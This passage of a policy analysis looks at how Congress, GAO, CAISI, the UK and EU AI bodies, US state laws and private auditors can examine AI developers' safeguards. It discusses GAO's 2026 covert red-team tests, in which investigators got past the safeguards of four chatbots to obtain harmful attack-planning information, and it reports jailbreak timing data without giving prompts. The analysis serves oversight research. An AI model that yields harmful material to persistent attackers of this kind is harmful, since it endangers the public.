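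Hawley also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on September 30. Altman declined, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Private meetings may inform the members who attend, but they don't produce sworn testimony that others can read and check.

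Members of the minority party in Congress can write to AI companies, but, as The Next Web noted, they can't convene a hearing or issue a subpoena. That is why House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson in August 2026 to ask him to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Hassan was also in the minority when she wrote to the seven companies. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans early hearings on AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

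If a company defies a committee's subpoena, the full chamber can hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which may decide not to prosecute. Individuals face up to a year in jail if convicted. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private party to comply. Lying under oath is a crime, which gives sworn testimony an advantage over GAO's interviews.

The Senate went to court to get records from Backpage, a classified advertising website that hosted ads for sex. In 2015 a subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee subpoenaed records of how the company screened its ads. The chief executive refused to comply, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. That August, a judge ordered him to produce the records. The subcommittee reported in January 2017 that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a child was for sale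 and then published the edited ads.

Backpage had presented its screening as a safeguard, and only its internal records showed how the screening worked in practice. An AI developer's records might contain nothing as damaging, but a committee could use the same procedure to get them. The process could be slow. In Backpage's case, more than a year passed between the subpoena and the subcommittee's report.

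### Keeping trade secrets

GAO must protect the company records it obtains. Under section 716 in the U.S. Code, GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it would have to, and GAO's staff face the same penalties for leaks as that agency's staff. This rule fits poorly when records come straight from a company, since no agency supplied them. But a general criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and GAO's own rules exempt confidential business information from public release.

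The older energy laws address confidentiality more directly. The U.S. Code's *Comptroller General, powers and duties* provides for public reports but restricts disclosure of trade secrets and other confidential information. Congress could adapt that approach for AI by letting GAO publish how often a safeguard failed while keeping its code and the prompts that defeated it secret.

A company would have more reason to worry about disclosure by Congress. Section 716 does not allow GAO to withhold information from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. A senator could read a trade secret aloud in a hearing, and the company would have no legal remedy against the senator. Committees can agree to keep documents confidential, but the company has to trust them to do so.

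### Should GAO have a right to developers' records?

The best argument for giving GAO a new right of access is that its existing rights don't match the risk a product poses. If an agency buys a few licenses, GAO can inspect the developer's invoices but not the safety tests for a product that hundreds of millions of people use. A law could fix this by listing the records GAO may see, such as filtering rules, test results and logs of serious failures.

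One objection to letting GAO inspect private companies is that its job is to examine the government. It could start to look like a regulator, and it might later have to audit a federal regulator that had relied on GAO's findings. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court also ruled that the Constitution bars Congress from giving the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, power to carry out the law, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General from office. GAO could therefore collect evidence for Congress but probably could not approve a model or order a developer to fix it. A law that confined GAO to reporting would meet most of this objection.

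Leaks are a more practical concern, particularly leaks of model weights and details of unfixed flaws. GAO would not need its own copy of either. The law could require GAO to inspect them at the developer's offices, as researchers have proposed for outside auditors, and let it take away only its notes and results.

Developers might also cooperate less. Eight companies spoke to GAO voluntarily in 2024, and if GAO could compel them, their lawyers might prepare every answer. Engineers might then be less willing to explain why a safeguard failed. GAO would learn significantly less from interviews, but it would lose little information about training data, because the companies had voluntarily given almost no detail about how they curated it.

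GAO may lack the staff to use the records, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that Congress should rebuild the in-house technical staff it lost in 1995. GAO's information technology group has also lost staff recently, and it would be competing for specialists with the companies it wanted to examine. Officials at all five agencies that GAO spoke to for its April 2026 review also said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made it harder to buy AI.

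Without a new law, a congressional committee could subpoena a narrow set of records, such as one model's safety test results, and borrow GAO specialists to analyze them. The committee would have the legal power to demand the records, which GAO lacks. Before giving GAO a permanent right to such records, Congress would also learn from this work how many specialists the agency needs.

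## What did GAO's covert testing in 2026 add?

GAO could not demand developers' internal records, but it could open accounts and use their products like any other customer. It did so for a performance audit (GAO-27-108814) that ran from December 2025 to October 2026. The safeguards responded in all four tests, but the testers still obtained usable harmful information in under 12 hours each time.

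### How GAO designed the tests

Senator Hassan requested the work as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee. GAO set out to describe how commercial AI "can be used for malicious purposes" to worsen national security risks and cause economic harm. One successful test is enough to show that misuse is possible. GAO would have needed many more tests to measure how often safeguards prevent it.

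After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, one for each kind of harm. It then picked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used generative AI platforms in April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the first three, had spoken to GAO for its 2024 assessment, but Grok's developer, SpaceXAI (previously xAI), had not. By selecting on usage, GAO tested products that many people rely on and avoided suspicion that it had looked for the weakest ones.

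GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Random assignment kept GAO from giving a platform the scenario it expected that platform to handle worst. But because each platform faced only one scenario, GAO could not separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the scenario. If safeguards had worked on both platforms in one scenario and failed on both in the other, the platforms that failed could have had weaker safeguards or faced a harder scenario. Running both scenarios on all four platforms, for a total of eight tests, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

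The companies did not know about the tests, so they could not prepare for them or give GAO's accounts special treatment. This is a major advantage over an arranged demonstration, particularly for monitoring, since a company may watch an account more or less closely if it knows an auditor is using it.

GAO recorded each test under the same seven questions, which covered what the platform provided, whether GAO could verify it and how the safeguards responded. To verify the material, investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts, including a commander at a big-city fire department. The experts also advised on which parts GAO could check safely, so GAO did not validate every step, as Radar Digital's *GAO* notes. GAO did find some factual errors, according to Mascaro. The finding that the information was usable depends partly on expert judgment, which is probably the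 best evidence anyone could responsibly collect.

In the published results, GAO calls the platforms A, B, C and D, with the letters also assigned at random. The letters hide which platform produced which material, but not whether a particular platform's safeguards failed, since all four tests had the same overall outcome.

### What one success proves

One covert test that gets past a safeguard proves that the safeguard can fail. If a developer claimed that its product never helps anyone plan an attack, one verified counterexample would refute the claim, however many other requests the product had refused. Such a result is much stronger evidence than GAO had in 2024, when it relied on developers' general warnings that their models could be misused.

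The result is not very surprising. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* cites a December 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although safeguards were improving. GAO's tests can't show that kind of improvement, because a safeguard that takes 11 hours to break and one that takes 10 minutes both count as failures.

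One test is also very weak evidence of how often a safeguard fails. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. When every attempt succeeds, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the success rate at which an unbroken run of successes would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is 100%.

With one success in one attempt, the lower end is 2.5%. GAO's result for a single platform is therefore consistent with such testers being able to defeat the product anywhere from once in 40 attempts to every time.

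With four successes in four attempts, the lower end is the rate *p* for which:

*p*⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.40

If the four tests are alike and independent, the true success rate is therefore between about 40% and 100%. GAO would have been very unlikely to get this result from products that resist such testers in a large majority of attempts. If the products resisted 80% of attempts, for example, the chance of four successes would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

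The tests differed because they involved four companies' products and two scenarios, and the testers may have improved with practice. If the platforms' failure rates differ, the 40% lower limit still applies to their average, as long as the tests are independent. But an individual platform's rate could be as low as 2.5% if the other three always failed.

More tests would narrow the range quickly. If GAO had succeeded in 35 out of 35 attempts on one platform, the lower end of the range would have been about 90%. Testing AI this way needs no travel, so repeated attempts would cost little. Checking the answers is the expensive part, but GAO could have checked a few in full and had experts grade the rest on paper. However, each extra success would add to the dangerous material GAO has to protect.

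### What counts as an attempt

These rates are for whole attempts, each of which could last for hours and include many prompts. The share of individual prompts that get past the safeguards could be far lower.

Suppose each harmful prompt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard. A tester who sends 300 prompts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A developer's report that its safeguard blocks 99% of harmful prompts and a GAO report that it defeated the safeguard could therefore both be true. Real prompts are not independent, because a tester learns from each refusal, and this would usually make success more likely.

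The result also depends on the user. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It also warns that generative AI empowers less-skilled people, but it would have to recruit beginners to find out whether they would succeed, because the success of professional investigators doesn't show that.

The tests also cannot show how many people misuse AI this way. Evidence of that has to come from police and company records. ABC News, for example, mentions that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. GAO concluded that misuse is a "growing risk". Its single round of tests is evidence of a risk, but GAO would need at least two comparable rounds to show from testing that the risk is growing.

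### Which platform is safest?

GAO's results don't show which platform had better safeguards, and they wouldn't even if GAO had published the platforms' names instead of just letters. All four tests had the same outcome, and differences in what the platforms produced could reflect the scenario, the testers' choices or chance.

A study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN was better suited to ranking chatbots. The researchers posed as users interested in committing violence and gave ten chatbots a range of American and European scenarios, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. They ran hundreds of tests, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), so they could compare how often each chatbot refused. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in most responses,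 while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, according to Taipei Times (2026).

The two studies' findings are compatible because a chatbot can refuse most requests and still provide harmful information to someone who keeps trying for hours. Claude did comparatively well in the first study, but GAO's testers still obtained harmful information from it. The refusal rates are more useful to a parent worried about an impulsive teenager, while GAO's tests are more useful to an official worried about a determined attacker.

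GAO would need many full attempts on each platform to rank platforms by how well they resist determined attackers. Suppose testers can defeat one platform in 80% of attempts and another in 50%. By a standard calculation, GAO would need about 40 attempts on each platform for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Four platforms would require about 160 attempts of up to 12 hours each.

### The missing comparison

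GAO says the information the platforms produced was not new. The danger, in its view, is that AI could assemble the information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO's tests measured only the time taken with AI, and its summary of its method does not mention anyone attempting the same task without AI.

An experiment could supply the second number. GAO would recruit people of similar ability and randomly give half an AI platform and the other half an ordinary search engine. Both groups would have the same task and deadline, and experts would grade the results without knowing which group had produced them. The task could be a harmless one of similar difficulty, to avoid producing dozens of attack plans. GAO would also have to switch off the AI-written answers that search engines now display, or both groups would be using AI.

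The search group's results could change the meaning of GAO's finding considerably:

- If most of the group never produced a usable plan, AI would be giving people an ability they otherwise lacked, which is worse than saving them time.
- If they succeeded after about 120 hours of work, or three full-time weeks, AI would have cut the time by at least 90%, and GAO's claim would be right.
- If they succeeded in 15 hours, 12 hours with AI would be a saving of only 20%. The safeguards would still have failed, but the failure would matter much less.

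GAO would also need to measure both groups' time in the same units. Someone who researches a subject for an hour each evening would take two weeks to do 14 hours of work. Comparing those two weeks with a 12-hour session with AI would make AI look far more useful than it was.

The comparison should also include the time spent checking the plan. GAO needed experts and site visits to find the errors in the platforms' output. A malicious user without such help might have to spend days checking it, or might act on a plan that would not work. But people who use a search engine also make mistakes, so only an experiment could show which group's plans were more reliable.

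GAO's estimate of weeks or months is still plausible. Its investigators and the experts they consulted know something about how long such research takes, and saving time is a main reason people use AI for ordinary work. But the estimate is closer to an informed opinion than to a measurement, so legislators have less reason to rely on it than on the 12-hour figure.

A second comparison, with the safeguards switched on and then off, would show how much the safeguards achieve. If the same testers needed 11 hours with them on and one hour with them off, the safeguards would have delayed the testers by ten hours and given the company more time to notice. If the testers needed 11 hours either way, the safeguards would have achieved almost nothing. GAO would need a company's cooperation, because customers can't switch the safeguards off.

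### What the companies replied

GAO interviewed officials from the four companies and printed their written comments. Anthropic's take up six pages and SpaceXAI's only one.

Anthropic accepted that persistent testers can extract harmful material from AI systems and said it took the finding seriously. But it also said it could not verify the findings, Mascaro reports. This is a reasonable complaint about the published report, because GAO removed specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse. Without these details, nobody outside GAO can repeat the tests.

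The complaint is weaker if GAO gave Anthropic the details privately. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. If the findings included transcripts and account names, Anthropic could find the conversations in its own logs and ask its own experts whether the answers were dangerous. If GAO provided only a summary, Anthropic had little to check. Either way, being unable to confirm a finding is not evidence against it, and Anthropic had already conceded the general point.

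Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. GAO tested in the spring and released its report in November, so the results may not apply to the current products. But the public was using the earlier models when GAO tested them, and the finding remains true of those models. Any audit that takes months will be open to the same objection, because developers replace their models often.

The redactions make Google's point harder to assess because readers don't know which version GAO used. GAO could settle the matter by repeating the tests on the current models shortly before publication. It should then add some new prompts to the old ones, in case a company has blocked only the originals.

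OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI said it works to improve safety with each release. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO collected similar statements in 2024, and almost any company would make them after a bad test result. They are more credible from a company that received GAO's detailed findings, because its engineers had a specific weakness to fix, but only another test could show that they had fixed it.

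### An old method in a new field

GAO has long sent investigators undercover to test how well organizations keep out fraud and other threats. In 2009 they carried concealed bomb parts past the guards at all ten federal buildings they tried. In 2014 they applied for subsidized health insurance by phone and online under 12 false identities, and obtained it for 11. In an investigation published in 2016, they set up three fake companies to seek licenses for radioactive material, and one got a license.

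The table gives exact 95% intervals for these tests, treating the attempts within each row as alike and independent.

| What GAO tested | Successes | Range of true success rates |
|---|---|---|
| One AI platform, 2026 | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| All four AI platforms, 2026 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Licenses for radioactive material, 2016 | 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% |
| Subsidized health insurance, 2014 | 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
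| Security at federal buildings, 2009 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

Small samples are therefore normal in GAO's undercover work. GAO uses them to show that a weakness exists, and can then examine the cause by other means. In the licensing case, regulators rejected two of the fake companies, so GAO could compare the checks that worked with the one that failed.

GAO also had clearer standards in the older cases. A guard is supposed to stop prohibited items, and an invented person is not entitled to a subsidy. GAO could ask the responsible agency for its records and recommend a remedy. With the AI platforms, GAO had no legal standard for how much resistance is enough and no right to the companies' records. Its report ends with concluding observations and has no recommendations section.

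A chatbot is also harder to test than a building entrance. Security at an entrance usually works much the same way from week to week, but a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently a minute later, and its developer can change it overnight. A single attempt is therefore weaker evidence of how a chatbot usually behaves.

The companies' ability to check GAO's evidence matters because GAO's staff can make mistakes. In 2010, GAO sent undercover applicants to 15 for-profit colleges and reported that staff at all of them had made deceptive or questionable statements. Later that year, GAO issued a corrected version that changed its account of several conversations, but it stood by its main conclusion. Errors in the AI transcripts would be harder for outsiders to find because GAO has good reason to keep the transcripts secret.

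### Which of the 2024 questions the tests answer

In 2024, developers told GAO that they monitor for misuse, and one said it restricts users who break its rules. The covert tests confirm that some safeguards of this kind operate even when the company doesn't know it is being audited. In each test, the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO combines these three responses in one question, so its results table doesn't show which platforms suspended an account or how long they took to do so. Suspending an account doesn't prevent misuse of information the user has already saved, though it may help the company identify the user.

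The tests also provided evidence on whether safeguards work, which GAO had left open. For one kind of misuse, the safeguards failed against these testers. The results are not evidence about the other five companies that GAO interviewed in 2024, or about safeguards for personal data, bias and copyrighted work.

GAO still does not know why the safeguards failed, because an outside tester would see the same result whatever the cause. A company's red team may never have tried the scenario before release, or may have tried it and found nothing. Either would call for better testing. The red team may instead have found the weakness and management may have released the model anyway, which would call for a change in who can stop a release. Or engineers may have made a repair that failed, which would call for better engineering.

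GAO can use the tests to ask a much better question in its next interviews. It could ask each of the four companies for the dated results of any pre-release tests of the scenario its product failed.

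## Which other examiners see more, and can Congress use what they find?

GAO tested the four platforms as an ordinary customer would, with the safeguards on and no access to company files. Other examiners can see more, but most need the developer's permission, and some publish very little.

| Examiner | What it can see | Can it compel access? | What it publishes | Can it act on a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
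| GAO | Public products, federal agencies' records and what companies volunteer | From agencies, but rarely from companies | Most of its reports, with sensitive details removed | No, but it can recommend action |
| CAISI (US) | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards or none | No | Very little since June 2026 | No, it gives developers feedback |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, some of them before release | No | Many results, often without naming the model | No |
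| EU AI Office | Documents, models and source code | Yes, since August 2026 | Companies' documents stay largely confidential | Yes, through fines and restrictions |
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Yes, for what their laws specify | Mainly summaries, while developers publish their own frameworks | Yes, through penalties |
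| Private auditors | What the developer agrees to show | No | What the contract allows | No |

### CAISI and its agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work call it CAISI.

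CAISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. These five companies include the makers of all four platforms in GAO's covert tests, but only four of the eight developers that GAO interviewed in 2024. The announcements do not cover the other four, which are Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI.

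By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST does not break down the evaluations by company or type of test.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a model measures what it can do. To find out how much the safeguards help, CAISI would also have to run the same tasks on the public version. GAO could not make that comparison from a customer's account. The total of 40 evaluations doesn't show how often CAISI has made that comparison.

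CAISI also focuses on national security. Its May announcement mentions models and information-sharing but not training data, so CAISI may be no better able than GAO to check how a developer filtered personal information.

Outsiders now learn little about the results of CAISI's model reviews. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on these reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI and its British counterpart still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had already asked the Commerce Department to explain, by September 1, reports that CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements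 (Khanna, 2026).

CAISI has also been short of money and leadership. The administration removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a House committee has voted to authorize twice that, Roll Call (2026) reported. The current sum is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The center has Republican supporters, including Senator Ted Budd, who argued in a letter to the administration that more of its research would help American developers of models and benchmarks (Budd, 2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute defines CAISI's current responsibilities, and that a bigger budget might not give it the authority to carry them out.

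The White House is taking more control of CAISI. It plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they will report to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others replied that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and even with more money the center would be of limited use to Congress if nobody outside the government could read its reports.

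### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, created a new way for the government to see models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners.

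Thirty days is plenty of time for a serious attempt to break a safeguard, since GAO's testers needed less than 12 hours. But the order calls for agencies to measure what a model can do, and it does not call for training data or the developer's own test results. It also does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

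The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework for this voluntary access, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

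The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

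Companies may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to tell Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls after 18 days. Two weeks into the dispute, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The order explicitly says it does not authorize licensing, and the pressure on Anthropic came from export law. But a developer deciding whether to share its next model will probably give more weight to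 what happened to Anthropic than to the order's wording.

The Anthropic case is also a rare example of a government acting on a finding about a safeguard. According to a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration on August 3, the department cited an undisclosed national security concern that was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). A jailbreak alone can't justify withdrawing a model. GAO got past the safeguards of all four platforms it tested, so a rule banning every model with a known jailbreak would have removed all four from the market.

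The senators therefore asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from fixable weaknesses and from abilities that create an unacceptable risk. They also asked what role CAISI plays and whether outside experts can help with the tests. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Members of Congress need that answer to interpret any result, because they can't judge what passing a test means without knowing how hard the test was.

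### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, but it publishes more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for each model's safeguards against biological misuse. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on a wide range of prohibited requests. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

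The institute could therefore show an improvement that GAO's single round of tests could not. Seven hours could discourage a casual user but would not stop a determined expert. The comparison also covers just two unnamed models and one kind of misuse, so it doesn't show how long a tester would need to extract someone's address from either model.

In July 2026 the institute and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the passage Khanna quotes, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks or carry out offensive operations during the tests. The examiners did not need an agreement with Moonshot, because anyone can download the model's weights. For the same reason, Moonshot can't fix the copies that people already have.

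Congress can use the institute's published work as it would any foreign government's research, but it can't subpoena the British government for the names of the two models or the prompts that defeated them. A committee would have a better chance of getting details of the Kimi assessment, because CAISI took part and should hold records of it.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that neither CAISI nor the British institute has. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the serious risks they find. The office is part of the European Commission, which can request the documents that the law requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. That could include a developer's full red-teaming results.

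If the documents are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the developer's software interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to fix a problem, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

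The Commission's enforcement powers over these models are only a few months old. They began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has the right to inspect source code but may not have enough engineers to read it.

The AI Office must protect trade secrets and has no duty to share a developer's documents with the US Congress, but the European rules could still help Congress indirectly. A developer that writes a detailed safety report for the office will normally keep a copy, and a congressional committee could subpoena that copy from an American company. The committee could ask for a specific document that it knows exists, which is much easier to enforce than a general request for information about safeguards. GAO could ask for the same document but would usually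 have no right to insist.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

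The law makes companies' statements somewhat better evidence, because a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. A company that falsely told GAO in 2024 that it did red teaming risked mainly embarrassment. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The failure of a filter that let through a few thousand home addresses would not normally meet that definition.

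Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Officials will learn from the incident reports about failures that companies notice and recognize as serious. The reports will be less useful for finding out whether a safeguard works in ordinary conditions. A company with poor monitoring might report no incidents because it missed them all.

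Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Models also change faster than the audit cycle. If a developer releases a new model every two months and the auditors examine one in January, it will release five more before the next audit.

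GAO's statutory right to agency records covers only federal agencies, so GAO can't use it to demand state files. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and the state's public records law exempts them. Congress could ask state officials to cooperate, or subpoena the reports from the companies that wrote them. A congressional committee could also subpoena the full version of an Illinois audit from the developer or the auditor if the public version left out important details.

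### Private auditors and levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for private audits is the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. They want independent auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge developers' practices against regulations, good industry practice and the developers' own policies. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine each company's models, and also the company itself, including how it makes safety decisions and uses AI internally.

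Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. The last column of the table applies each level to the same invented example, an audit of a filter that removes personal data.

| Level | What the level involves | What an auditor might conclude about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly covers one system; the recommended starting point for advanced AI | The model revealed little personal data in the tests, if the company described the system accurately |
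| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks; the near-term goal for leading developers | The company has a filter, and logs and interviews agree that staff ran it on the datasets the auditor checked |
| 3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims on trust; not yet feasible | The auditor confirmed most of this independently but could not rule out a determined deception |
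| 4 | Rules out deception serious enough to change the conclusion; not yet feasible | The company did not hide a dataset or alter the logs in a way that matters |

An auditor who reached the fourth level would still need to measure the filter's catch rate, because a company can be honest about a filter that misses 40% of identification numbers. Assurance levels describe how much confidence to place in the evidence, so a reader still has to look at the result.

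The most obvious objection is that an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays it and can hire another one next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They propose that a nonprofit body with government-approved standards supervise the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They modeled this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

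Several of the paper's writers work for organizations that assess AI models or companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organizations could gain work from an audit requirement. But the writers' experience also makes them better informed about what companies refuse to show, and the paper criticizes current practice in their own industry. Developers can now strongly influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and what the assessors publish.

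Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough audit takes eight specialists three months, or two person-years of work. Auditing ten developers annually would need 20 full-time specialists. If each developer also released six models a year, and each release needed four people for a month, the releases would require another 20. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue could afford to pay 40 people between them, but finding 40 with the right skills who don't already work for a developer would be harder.

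Frequent reviews are expensive, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or software. They recommend stating the conditions under which each finding holds and treating it as expired when those conditions change. Automated checks would cover the parts that change quickly, and auditors would return for major releases and serious incidents.

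Congress would not automatically see the full results. Under the proposal, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive complete reports, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Lawmakers could change this by requiring auditors to report to a federal agency. A House bill would require licensed auditors to report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. GAO could then request the reports from CAISI under its usual right to agency records.

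### What GAO could learn by auditing CAISI

GAO can already ask for CAISI's records, because CAISI is part of a federal department. If GAO audited CAISI, it would review the government's tests of AI models and would learn about the companies only through what CAISI had received or found.

A sensible audit would start with a list of every evaluation. For each one, GAO could record the model, the dates, the type of misuse and whether the safeguards were on. It could then check the test plan against the raw results, and the results against CAISI's report to the developer. If CAISI found a weakness, GAO would look for a later test showing whether the developer had fixed it.

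There are few enough files for GAO to read them all. If it instead picked ten of 40 evaluations at random and found a proper follow-up test in all ten, it could be 95% confident only that no more than nine of the 40 lacked one, and those nine might include evaluations of the most dangerous models.

This evidence would be much better than the 2024 interviews. CAISI has technical expertise and less financial interest than the developer in a favorable result. Where CAISI tested a model with and without safeguards, GAO could report how much difference the safeguards made. Because CAISI has agreements with all four companies, GAO could also compare CAISI's files with the results of its own covert tests. If CAISI had found the same weakness before release, GAO could establish what the government knew, when it told the company and whether anyone retested the model.

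GAO could also use drafts, emails and interviews with former staff to examine whether political officials had changed or delayed CAISI's findings. This question matters more now that CAISI's officials are moving closer to the White House. A clear set of legal duties for CAISI would make the audit easier. Without one, GAO would have to judge CAISI mainly against its agreements, its own procedures and instructions from the administration.

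Secrecy would limit what GAO could tell the public. GAO can review classified material and write classified reports, so a congressional committee might learn much more than other readers. But the new framework gives the NSA a central role, so the administration might argue that some of the records fall under the foreign intelligence exception to GAO's right to sue. Records held in the White House could also be hard to obtain, as GAO found when it sued Vice President Cheney.

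Trade secrets should be a smaller obstacle to GAO's access, because a promise of confidentiality to a developer does not by itself end GAO's right to see an agency's records. But GAO would have to protect the information, and might again identify companies by letter instead of by name. The executive order also allows nondisclosure and intellectual property terms. If those terms required officials to return or delete a developer's files after a test, GAO could inspect only what the agency had kept.

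A more basic limit is that the agreements are voluntary, so GAO can't use CAISI to obtain a training dataset or internal test report that the developer never shared. GAO also couldn't assume that the model CAISI tested was identical to the one the company later sold. And if developers expected GAO to read everything they gave CAISI, some might share less, although their interest in good relations with the government would discourage them from holding back, particularly after Anthropic's experience with export controls.

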